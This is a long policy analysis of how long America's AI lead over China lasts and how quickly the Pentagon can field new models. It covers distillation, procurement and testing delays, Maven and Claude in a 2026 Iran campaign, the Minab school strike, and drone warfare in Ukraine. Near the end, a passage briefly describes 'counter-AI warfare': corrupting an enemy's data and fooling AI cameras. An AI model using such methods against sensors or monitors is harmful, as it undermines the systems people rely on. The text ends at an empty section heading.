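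佘 (2026) presents the Chinese side of the argument in a commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, did Kimi K3.1 Pro save face?"). After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released nothing that attracted much notice, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models. Many people took the silence as an admission that Chinese models depended on distillation. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, including a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another. 佘 argues that distillation can help a company follow but not lead, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released despite the new defences, is the clearest evidence that Chinese models don't depend on it.

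Neither the gap between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the release that ended it proves much. The gap lasted 99 days, which is ordinary for Moonshot, whose earlier main models came out between 82 and 117 days apart, going by the release dates in Epoch's data. Kimi K3.1 Pro could also have been trained on answers that Moonshot collected before the defences went up, or on answers that got past them. Its new architecture does not rule out distillation, because a company can design its own model and still train it on output from another company's model.

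If distillation is the main reason the lead closes, the United States could lengthen its lead by controlling access to its models. If distillation is only a minor reason, American companies would lose customers to such controls and the lead would grow by only a few weeks. The best test will be whether the gap widens over the next several releases, now that the defences are in place.

### What keeps a lead open

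American export controls on advanced chips have applied to China since October 2022. Chinese developers still narrowed the gap, from 14 months at its widest to four months or less by some measures, but nobody knows how close they would be with unlimited chips. The controls also affect how many copies of a model China can run and how fast, which comparisons of single models don't measure. scaling01 points out that both would matter in a war. Two countries with equally good models could differ greatly in how many analysts or hackers those models could replace.

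Secrecy slows a follower by making it rediscover what the leader knows. Its value depends on security, and American companies are not on course to keep out a determined state, as Parrack warned. Limits on access, such as those on Mythos, stop competitors from learning from a model's answers but also reduce what its developer can learn from users. That could set the developer back. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed developers to pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company that publishes its weights sees much less of that feedback, because others run the model on their own machines.

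### Models that nobody outside has tested

The largest uncertainty is about unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Mythos gives a rough idea of the size of the error. Anthropic's staff had a version of it on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the version announced. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, so an index of public models would have recorded that level of ability three and a half months after Anthropic's staff had it.

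Chinese developers may hold models back too, so the actual lead is:

actual lead = public lead + time American developers hold models back − time Chinese developers hold models back

If the public lead is three months, and American developers hold their models back for three and a half months before release while Chinese developers hold theirs back for one, the actual lead is five and a half months. If American developers held theirs back for one month and Chinese developers for four, the two countries would be level. The first case seems more likely, because American companies spend longer on safety testing and Chinese companies have reason to release quickly to attract users. But a Chinese model built for the state might never appear on a public index.

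Each government can ask its own companies what they have but has to guess what the other side's companies have. Washington could know that an American company had made a breakthrough without knowing whether a Chinese company was nine months from matching it or had already done so. If the Chinese company released a matching model, Washington would learn that the lead had ended, but it may have ended weeks or months earlier. Beijing can see how far its models are behind the ones American companies sell, but a three-month gap could falsely reassure it if the models it most needs to worry about are still inside American laboratories.

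## How long procurement, security approval and testing take

Recent estimates put the American lead at three to eight months. A single American security approval can take 12 to 18 months, so a rival could match a new model before the US armed forces had permission to use it. The number of steps the Pentagon has to repeat for each new model determines whether this happens every time or only with the first.

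### One new model's route through the Pentagon

Suppose an American company that has never worked with the Pentagon finishes a new model, and the Pentagon wants to use it on a classified network to plan operations.

Awarding the contract may be the quickest step, since the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that one flexible type of contract now takes as little as 45 days to award. But Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has too few acquisition officers who can write contracts priced by usage instead of at a fixed price. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists traditional purchasing timetables among the problems the Pentagon and four other agencies have had in buying AI.

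The company then needs an authority to operate. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting that approval in under six months. Congress has passed a law allowing one service to accept another's approval, but the second service often repeats the whole review.

The model also has to run on computers that the Pentagon has approved for secret data. The Pentagon takes six to 18 months to accredit one of its own facilities, or more than two years if the facility is classified or complex. Any engineer without a security clearance has to wait most of a year for one before starting meaningful work.

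Someone also has to test whether the model does the job well. Kane and Chaudhry do not say how long this typically takes, but they report that the Pentagon relies on tests that vendors supply for their own products.

| Step | Time | Needed again for the next model? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 45 days at best | No, if it covers later versions |
| Authority to operate | 12 to 18 months | Often |
| Accrediting a computing facility | 6 to 18 months, or over 2 years if classified or complex | No |
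| Clearance for an engineer | Most of a year | No |
| Access to data | No standard time | Mostly no |
| Evaluation | No standard time | Yes |

If all these steps ran at once, the whole process would take as long as the slowest step. The Pentagon might finish in 12 to 18 months if it already had an accredited facility. By then, a rival seven months behind would have had a matching model for five to 11 months. If the Pentagon also had to accredit a new classified facility, it would need more than two years.

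Real programmes have taken about as long. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) describe one that helps military headquarters process large amounts of data. A basic working version took 18 months, and spreading it around the world took another six months. Plumb and Horowitz, both former senior Pentagon officials, present this as a success.

For the next model, the Pentagon would mainly have to repeat the authorization and the evaluation. A state with a lasting lead can therefore tolerate a slow start if it learns to complete those two steps quickly.

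### The 30-day rule and its results

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to remove these delays in a memo of 9 January 2026. It set out the AI Acceleration Strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to make this a main criterion when choosing suppliers. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. Offices that refuse to share data with the Pentagon's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth also set a six-month deadline for the first demonstrations from seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for planning campaigns.

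This was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Thirty days was much shorter than the 18 months Microsoft had recently needed to get GPT-4 onto the government's secure cloud.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, has had mixed results. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. In June 2026, ChatGPT was due in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). Both models arrived on 31 August, almost nine months after the original announcement (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing for unclassified work alone (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

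Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026, according to a CNAS essay by Joshua Marcuse, who works for Google and so has an interest in the story. This was an update from an existing supplier, whereas adding ChatGPT, from a new supplier, took most of a year. If the Pentagon could get updates this quickly from every supplier, authorization would stop being the main delay for unclassified office software.

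Classified networks matter more for fighting. Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model the Pentagon allowed on them. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies on 1 May. These agreements only start the process, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon did not add testers, computing facilities or lawyers to match.

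On 5 June, President Trump added to the pressure with a White House memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He wanted frontier models available to national security staff "without delay", and gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that staff could use models as good as the public's. Kane and Chaudhry say the memorandum requires deployment within a month, but the 30-day limit appears only in Hegseth's strategy. They also object that Trump made no office responsible for checking the models' reliability and directed no money to the work. Trump did order the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard testing methods by early October. Because White House officials review these before publication and some may stay classified, outsiders may not learn whether the agencies met the deadline.

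The pace-setting projects missed their July deadline. Kane and Chaudhry write that by mid-August the Pentagon had said nothing about the projects' progress. It had also missed deadlines for three bodies that Congress had authorized to improve AI oversight and testing, including a team to evaluate models and a protected environment for trying them out.

Guidance on writing military software with AI took effect on 8 September, as Harper reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Two months later its organisers issued a timetable, which Vincent describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They plan to nominate a commander by 7 January and to have a first working version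 by 1 October 2027. They also have to consult Congress, because the new command needs a change in the law. Even this accelerated schedule takes a year from the announcement, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead.

Kane and Chaudhry credit the strategy with removing rules that should have gone long ago. The remaining delays come mostly from shortages of engineers, computers and testers, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot fix by waiving rules.

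### GenAI.mil and fighting power

GenAI.mil is the clearest success so far, although it launched a month before Hegseth's strategy, 54 days after the order. It had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July, and by September more than two million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is more than half of the Pentagon's roughly 3.5 million employees. About half a million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

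Most of the known examples are office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI could draft a report for Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that nobody has established whether the work is any good.

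A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks. These orders, which tell units what to do in a campaign, usually take nine to 12 months. If the faster orders are as good as those written the old way, they could matter a great deal in a crisis, because a force could act months earlier. But the official gave no evidence that they were as good.

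The user numbers show that the Pentagon can quickly spread software that needs no new equipment and little retraining. They also mean that hundreds of thousands of people are getting used to working with AI, which should make later tools easier to introduce. But the numbers don't measure whether AI has increased fighting power. To find that out, the Pentagon would have to compare units with and without the tools in realistic exercises, and see which found more targets, made fewer mistakes or kept more of their equipment running.

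Office work is also a poor way to exploit a short lead, because a Chinese staff officer with a model seven months older could probably draft a report almost as quickly. For this kind of work, using a good model widely matters much more than having the newest one.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Physical systems take longer than office software because they face more obstacles. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, studied autonomous drones because they are among the hardest cases, and sorted the obstacles into eight groups.

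| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | AI that can reason about a scene takes too long to decide when it runs on a drone's small computer |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent a decade pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters, though some units left the drones behind when they went to war |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office bought the aircraft part of the Switchblade attack drone and another bought the munition |
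| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone to pay for a better one |
| Industrial challenges | The United States relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing and evaluation | The law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions |
| Integration | Operators of the Army's larger drones train for at least a year |
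| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

The groups overlap, and solving one problem can expose another. The Army could order units to fly Shadow drones alongside Apache helicopters, for example, but the equipment was as much of an obstacle as the Army's culture. The drones took too long to launch and could not handle some weather that the helicopters could, and crews who were already busy also had to control the drone from a badly integrated cockpit.

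A technical lead helps directly with only the first barrier. A better model might recognise targets more accurately or run on a smaller computer, but it cannot make batteries or secure Congress's approval to retire an aircraft. AI might also shorten some of the paperwork and software testing, but Steckler expects even software-only tools to face staff resistance and integration problems.

### Replicator and LUCAS

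The Biden administration started the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to get around the usual delays, and promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Most of these were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The Pentagon paid for Replicator from the existing budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force to avoid setting up a new organisation. The services insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. Some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. American industry's limited ability to build drones in large numbers made the problem worse.

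The LUCAS attack drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year after its maker, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. The company, which may have had as few as 15 employees, won the contract through a programme that the Pentagon had created in 2022 to buy new technology quickly.

SpektreWorks also had a proven design to copy, because it reverse-engineered LUCAS from Iran's Shahed drones. LUCAS is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon can buy a simple weapon quickly from a small company, but weaker evidence that it can quickly turn a new AI model into a weapon nobody has built before. It is also unclear how many LUCAS drones the company can produce. A few dozen might help in a raid, but a war with China would use enormous numbers. Ukraine alone uses about 9,000 drones a day.

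### How much delay war removes

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. It now takes as little as two weeks. If a country could test and approve every new AI model that quickly, even a three-month lead would leave plenty of time to use it.

Ukraine manages this partly because it is fighting for survival and partly because the drones are cheap. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a small drone controlled by a human pilot, but it would be a much worse way to test an AI system that chose targets for a whole army, because a fault could kill many people before anyone noticed it.

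Once approval takes only two weeks, other steps take longer. Soldiers say new pilots of the small drones need about three months to become even minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025 because autonomous systems could not yet replace them. It has also tried for years to stop depending on Chinese components but has not fully succeeded.

Steckler uses this experience to predict what would happen if the United States fought a total war with a country such as China. He expects political obstacles to fall first, as Congress passes budgets quickly and public opposition fades. Bureaucracy would also speed up, as it did after Pearl Harbor, when the US government took only weeks to set up a War Production Board with sweeping powers over industry. Officers might cling to familiar methods at first, as some Ukrainian leaders did when they dismissed small drones as too crude,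 but they would change their minds after suffering losses.

The remaining barriers would be harder to remove. More money and talent would help with technical problems, though perhaps not the hardest ones. Testing would speed up, but commanders would still refuse equipment that put their own troops at unacceptable risk, and they would want to keep control over the use of force. Above all, manufacturers could not produce parts they had never learned to make. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American weapons cannot use Chinese components. Even in an urgent war, new doctrine, training and supply systems would take time.

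Delays have shrunk much less in smaller wars. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, but waited years for them. Steckler writes that hundreds of people died because of the delays. Those wars did not threaten the survival of the United States, so the ordinary procedures mostly stayed in place.

This is a problem for a government that hopes to exploit a short lead. Ukraine cut its approval times after Russia had invaded. A leading state that wanted to act before its rival caught up would have to make most of its preparations in peacetime, when the barriers are highest. If it waited for a war to lower them, it could lose months of its lead and would have to train its forces while they were under attack.

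### Whether testing is a delay or a condition of use

Hegseth's strategy lists testing among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate. He wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he has also said that barriers such as testing "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

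Some of the record supports him. In 2012 the Navy gave Northrop Grumman an urgent contract for an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, and it flew a year later. The Pentagon spent six more years on development and testing before clearing it for operations in 2019. After accidents and upgrades, the Navy decided to get rid of it in 2024. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, concede that security reviews suit software that rarely changes. When a developer updates a model every few months, the version officials reviewed is often obsolete before they finish the paperwork.

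Rushing development or testing can also delay a weapon or make it less effective. The THAAD missile defence system began testing in 1995 and failed for years. Its manufacturer told Congress that the causes were rushed development and poor quality control, and the first system did not enter service until 2008. The Switchblade reached troops fairly quickly, but it performed badly in Ukraine because limited early testing had left it unprepared for electronic jamming.

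The main reply to Hegseth is that people will not use a system they do not trust. Kane and Chaudhry argue that commanders field only equipment that has passed a test they believe in, so a model that skips the test may reach the network but go unused. The warship captain who put off an AI update while fighting the Houthis is a single example. In a civilian survey by the software company WalkMe, cited by Rogelberg, more than half of workers said they had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9 percent trusted AI with complex tasks.

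The argument is weaker for office work, where trust matters less because someone who spots a mistake in a draft report can correct it. Two million people have used GenAI.mil in a week, although the Pentagon has little capacity to evaluate the platform's models independently.

People can also trust a system too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had become used to accepting their output. The Patriot had been tested for decades, so testing alone does not prevent such accidents. Tests must include the conditions in which a system fails, and crews must learn what those conditions are. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University similarly says in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) that good testing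 helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits.

The Pentagon has reduced its ability to do this work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Steckler puts the cuts at nearly 74 percent of the staff and 80 percent of the budget, while Kane and Chaudhry say the office lost about half its staff. The office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

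The other obvious candidate for the job is the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, but government auditors found that it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, Oliverio reports. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. Kane and Chaudhry say the division had begun to develop clearer testing methods in the spring, but then lost staff to a government buyout programme and an order to return to the office.

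These cuts could slow the Pentagon down. If more suppliers release updates to the military on the same day as to the public, evaluation will become the slowest step the Pentagon has to repeat for each model. It could skip evaluating models used to draft reports and lose little. If it skipped evaluating models used to choose targets, it would have to accept either unknown error rates or commanders who hesitated to use the system.

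Kane and Chaudhry suggest that the Pentagon give fast-changing models provisional security approval and monitor them continuously, but still require an independent test of whether each model can do its job. In 2024 the XVIII Airborne Corps ran such a test on the targeting system Maven, which identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. No more recent results are public. Designing a test takes time, but repeating it on the next model should take much less, so a well-staffed testing office might be able to keep up with a new release every few months.

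## Doctrine and training, and what AI has changed in war

A new system can pass every test and still add little in combat if the units that receive it don't change how they fight. Steckler saw this happen as an officer in the US Army's helicopter force, which spent more than a decade trying to work with drones.

### Drones in helicopter units

The Army's first attempt, in Iraq in 2006, went well. A unit called Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The colonel in charge said the aircraft succeeded in 80 percent of missions when working alone and in up to 95 percent when working together. The task force kept changing its equipment and software, and used drones for whatever a mission needed, such as extending the range of its radios.

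In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches and Shadow drones under one command, mainly to fill in for scout helicopters it was retiring. It chose the Shadow because soldiers already knew it and an Apache pilot could take control of it. The drones' job was to find targets for the helicopters, so the units barely changed how they fought. One officer described the aim as moving drone operators from a surveillance mindset to "a gun pilot mentality". Steckler objects that nobody also tried to change how the Apache pilots thought.

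Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow for surveillance, but a former operator said helicopter units saw it as "just a liability". Crews stopped relying on it because they had better surveillance aircraft. The Army still kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It named Steckler's squadron the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing the programme would end, the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing.

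The Shadow was an ageing drone with faults, so a better one might have succeeded even in units that kept their old habits. But the crews already knew that the pairing didn't work, and the Army took ten years to act on it. Officers won promotion by reporting success, and crews had few ways to tell their superiors about the problem. An armed force that works this way could count a new AI model as adopted long after its units had stopped using it.

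The warship captain put off an available AI update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis. Steckler thinks the captain distrusted the software because the Navy lacked doctrine and training for using it in combat. Waiting may have been sensible, since the update could have failed in unfamiliar ways while the ship was under missile attack. The Replicator drones also reached units without any new doctrine for fighting with them.

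### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The war with Iran is the best evidence so far that a new model can matter quickly. It began on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry write that this was more than double the opening pace of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Computer vision, a type of AI that recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around each possible target. An officer can select a target, compare the aircraft that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's founding director, said people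 had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

Claude quickly scans and summarises documents for Maven's users, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A former Maven technology chief said language models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, said computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS traces the fivefold gain from language models to an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so one person may be the only source for it.

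Processing a target is also different from hitting it. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days average about 340 a day, and even the first day's total was roughly what staff could process with computer vision alone. Claude may have saved staff time or helped them choose better targets, but the number of strikes does not show that it did. Accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry say the American command used Claude to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Albergotti reports that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while fixed military sites come from a list the United States has compiled over decades.

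The Pentagon had also been preparing for years. It started Project Maven in 2017. Google withdrew the following year after employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In 2024 the version used in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources. That November, 15 months before the war, Palantir announced that it was bringing Claude to classified networks.

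A rival seven months behind could have built a model as good as Claude was in November 2024 well before the first strike on Iran. But the rival would still have needed its own version of Maven, with data connections and trained staff. For a force that already has these, a better model might bring gains within months, which would make a continuing lead worth having.

Even a prepared force may find it hard to switch models. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said he could not "just turn on a few other models", because connecting one to classified systems takes so much work.

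### What the speed achieved

The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Almost nine months later the United States still had no conclusive victory, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Khamenei's son was leading the country, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was "mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Steckler makes the same complaint and compares the strike count to the tally of bombs dropped on Vietnam.

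AI may not be much to blame. Bombing has often failed to make governments give in, and a slower campaign might have done no better. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers intended. But American forces had a far larger lead over Iran's than a few months of AI progress could give them over China's. If that lead did not bring political success, faster targeting based on a seven-month lead in AI is unlikely to bring it against a much stronger opponent.

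It is also unclear how accurate the targeting was. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody, even inside the programme, knows how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. In the XVIII Airborne Corps' 2024 test, still the latest made public, Maven got 40% of objects wrong and human analysts 16%. That test came before the war, and Maven may have caught up with the analysts or overtaken them since.

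People are supposed to catch the errors before anyone fires, but they have less time for each one as the number of targets grows. Army leaders want units to be able to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. If a team of 20 divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

Israel's Lavender system gives some idea of what can happen at that speed. According to a *+972 Magazine* investigation cited by Kane and Chaudhry, it marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it was wrong about 10 percent of them, or some 3,700 people, and reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

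### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which is beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. In July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175 deaths. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school, but by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

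Journalists have pieced together much of what went wrong. The United States had classified the building as part of a naval facility before it became a school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, and they relied on seven-year-old imagery. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to check the outdated intelligence. An American official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

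Many critics at first blamed AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was the likelier cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. Albergotti thinks AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school. Kane and Chaudhry also blame the wider targeting system, including its disconnected databases. However, O'Connor summarises some other reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

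The known facts fit a failure that began long before Claude joined Maven. Speed could still have made the failure harder to catch, because reviewers had so many targets to check at once, but no published evidence shows that they ran short of time at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. A better model would have helped only if somebody had given it the analyst's note or told it to check the list against newer sources.

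AI could in principle make strikes safer by doing that, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm.

### The argument that speed is itself an advantage

Cooper said in March that AI tools let his commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". On this view, a force that finds and hits targets sooner destroys weapons before the enemy can use them, and its opponent has to keep responding to situations that have already changed. MeriTalk mentions an exercise in which one unit cut the time between receiving intelligence and engaging a target from hours to minutes.

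CSIS holds that Maven can make targeting faster "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". If officers spend less time gathering data, they could spend more time deciding what to strike, provided commanders don't use the saved time for more strikes instead. In Iran, according to Feldstein, commanders used these systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible.

The campaign is also a poor test of what speed is worth against moving targets. Unlike a building, a mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would be hunting ships and launchers, and the side that found them first could win battles as a result, which is a good reason to want a system like Maven. If both sides already had one, it is less clear how much a model seven months newer would add, because people, aircraft and missiles would still take time to act on what it found.

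### Training and autonomy in Ukraine

Ukraine has changed its way of fighting faster than any other country in recent years, but it has still needed large numbers of trained people. It has more than 30 drone training centres, and one analyst estimates that at least 80 percent of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Ukrainian pilots take about three months to become useful. The US Army's new course on small drones lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps' courses last two to 15 days. Steckler doubts that anyone yet knows whether these courses can produce pilots good enough for a modern battlefield.

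AI has made drone pilots more effective without replacing them. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, guidance software can keep the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. A Ukrainian company sells a module that does this for $300. A March 2025 report cited by Steckler found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remained imprecise. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes Bumblebee, a drone that can carry out the last part of an attack by itself and had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025.

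Full autonomy was much further off. When Steckler wrote in August 2026, every unmanned system in Ukraine still needed at least one human pilot, and many needed a crew. The head of the company that sells the $300 module said in January that people overstated progress on swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another. Many units preferred a simpler answer to jamming, a long fibre-optic cable connecting the drone to its pilot.

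Frontier models contributed little to these gains. A small drone cannot carry a computer powerful enough to run one, and American weapons have had automatic target recognition and terminal guidance for decades. In Ukraine, these features became cheaper and were fitted to more drones. Russia was able to do the same with smuggled Western chips. Its Lancet attack drone costs $30,000 to $35,000, and trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. When operators report a weakness, the manufacturer responds within weeks, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. An advantage in this kind of AI can therefore disappear faster than a lead in frontier models.

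### How well China's armed forces could absorb AI

*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, compares three ways of adopting military AI. Western forces test their weapons thoroughly and document compliance with rules, so the weapons are reliable but arrive slowly. Russia sends imperfect weapons to the front and improves them there. Ruzic thinks China combines Western technology with Russian speed. Its civilian companies pass AI to the armed forces through established channels, the state sets technical standards for both, and industrial policy supports the work even in peacetime.

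Ruzic estimates that Western acquisition takes five to ten years and that adversaries adapt in six to 18 months. These figures are not comparable, because developing a new weapon takes much longer than modifying an existing one, so they don't show that an American lead of seven months would be worthless in the field. Most of the evidence for fast adaptation comes from Russia at war. For China, Ruzic infers how the system works from outward signs, such as official papers and a March 2026 exercise off Zhuhai in which unmanned boats coordinated patrols and interceptions without facing fire or jamming.

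In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that war was moving towards "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps a force to sense, decide and act at every level. Wang Ronghui developed a version called "dissipative warfare" in two articles in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, in 2023 and 2025. The aim is to create growing disorder in the enemy's military, political and economic systems by acting and reassessing faster than the enemy can recover. Ruzic reads this as a plan to exploit the time American forces spend on human review and certification. In 2024 an American defence intelligence official told reporters that China's military wants to strike "large numbers of targets swiftly and at scale", SpaceNews reported.

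A force could carry out such a plan without the world's best model if its officers could act quickly. That may be hard for Chinese officers. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and the Communist Party strongly emphasizes loyalty and central control. For years the Chinese military's own press has complained of officers who cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or deal with the unexpected. Beijing might welcome AI as a way to compensate for weak junior officers, since headquarters could use it to direct more of the fighting. But units that depended on headquarters would be in trouble if jamming cut them off or if the AI were working from false data.

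China's forces also have far less combat experience. They last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so hardly any serving officer has commanded troops in a large battle. Exercises can teach a lot, as the XVIII Airborne Corps found with Maven, but they don't reliably show how people behave when a system fails under fire. American forces have now used AI in a real campaign, though against a much weaker opponent. How much they learn from it depends on whether they check the results. As Lewis told O'Connor, a force that does not assess its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are helping or hurting.

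None of this gives a reliable figure for China's adoption lag. The lag could be shorter than America's for cheap drones, where Chinese factories dominate, and longer for a system like Maven, which needs officers from different services to share data and trust one another's judgement.

China is also reportedly preparing to fight an opponent with better AI. Steckler describes training in "counter-AI warfare", in which soldiers learn to corrupt an enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and attack the infrastructure that stores the data. Some of these methods can be very simple. In one test, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Tricks like these need no frontier model, so China could use them to reduce an American advantage on the battlefield while its own models were still months behind.

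## Frontier models in the hands of private firms

Private companies own the American frontier models and decide what to train, release and keep to themselves, whereas the US government owned the first atomic bombs from the start. Even an armed force with good doctrine, trained staff and quick approvals cannot use a model that its owner has not supplied.

Before a security review can start, officials have to find out that a new capability exists, which may not happen until the company announces it. They then have to obtain the model on terms that both sides accept. To make the lead last, they have to keep rivals from getting the same model, although the company may want to sell it worldwide.

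The government has only limited influence over a company as a customer, but far more when it threatens the company's sales to everyone else. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. When the Pentagon later blacklisted the company, Anthropic said the decision had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

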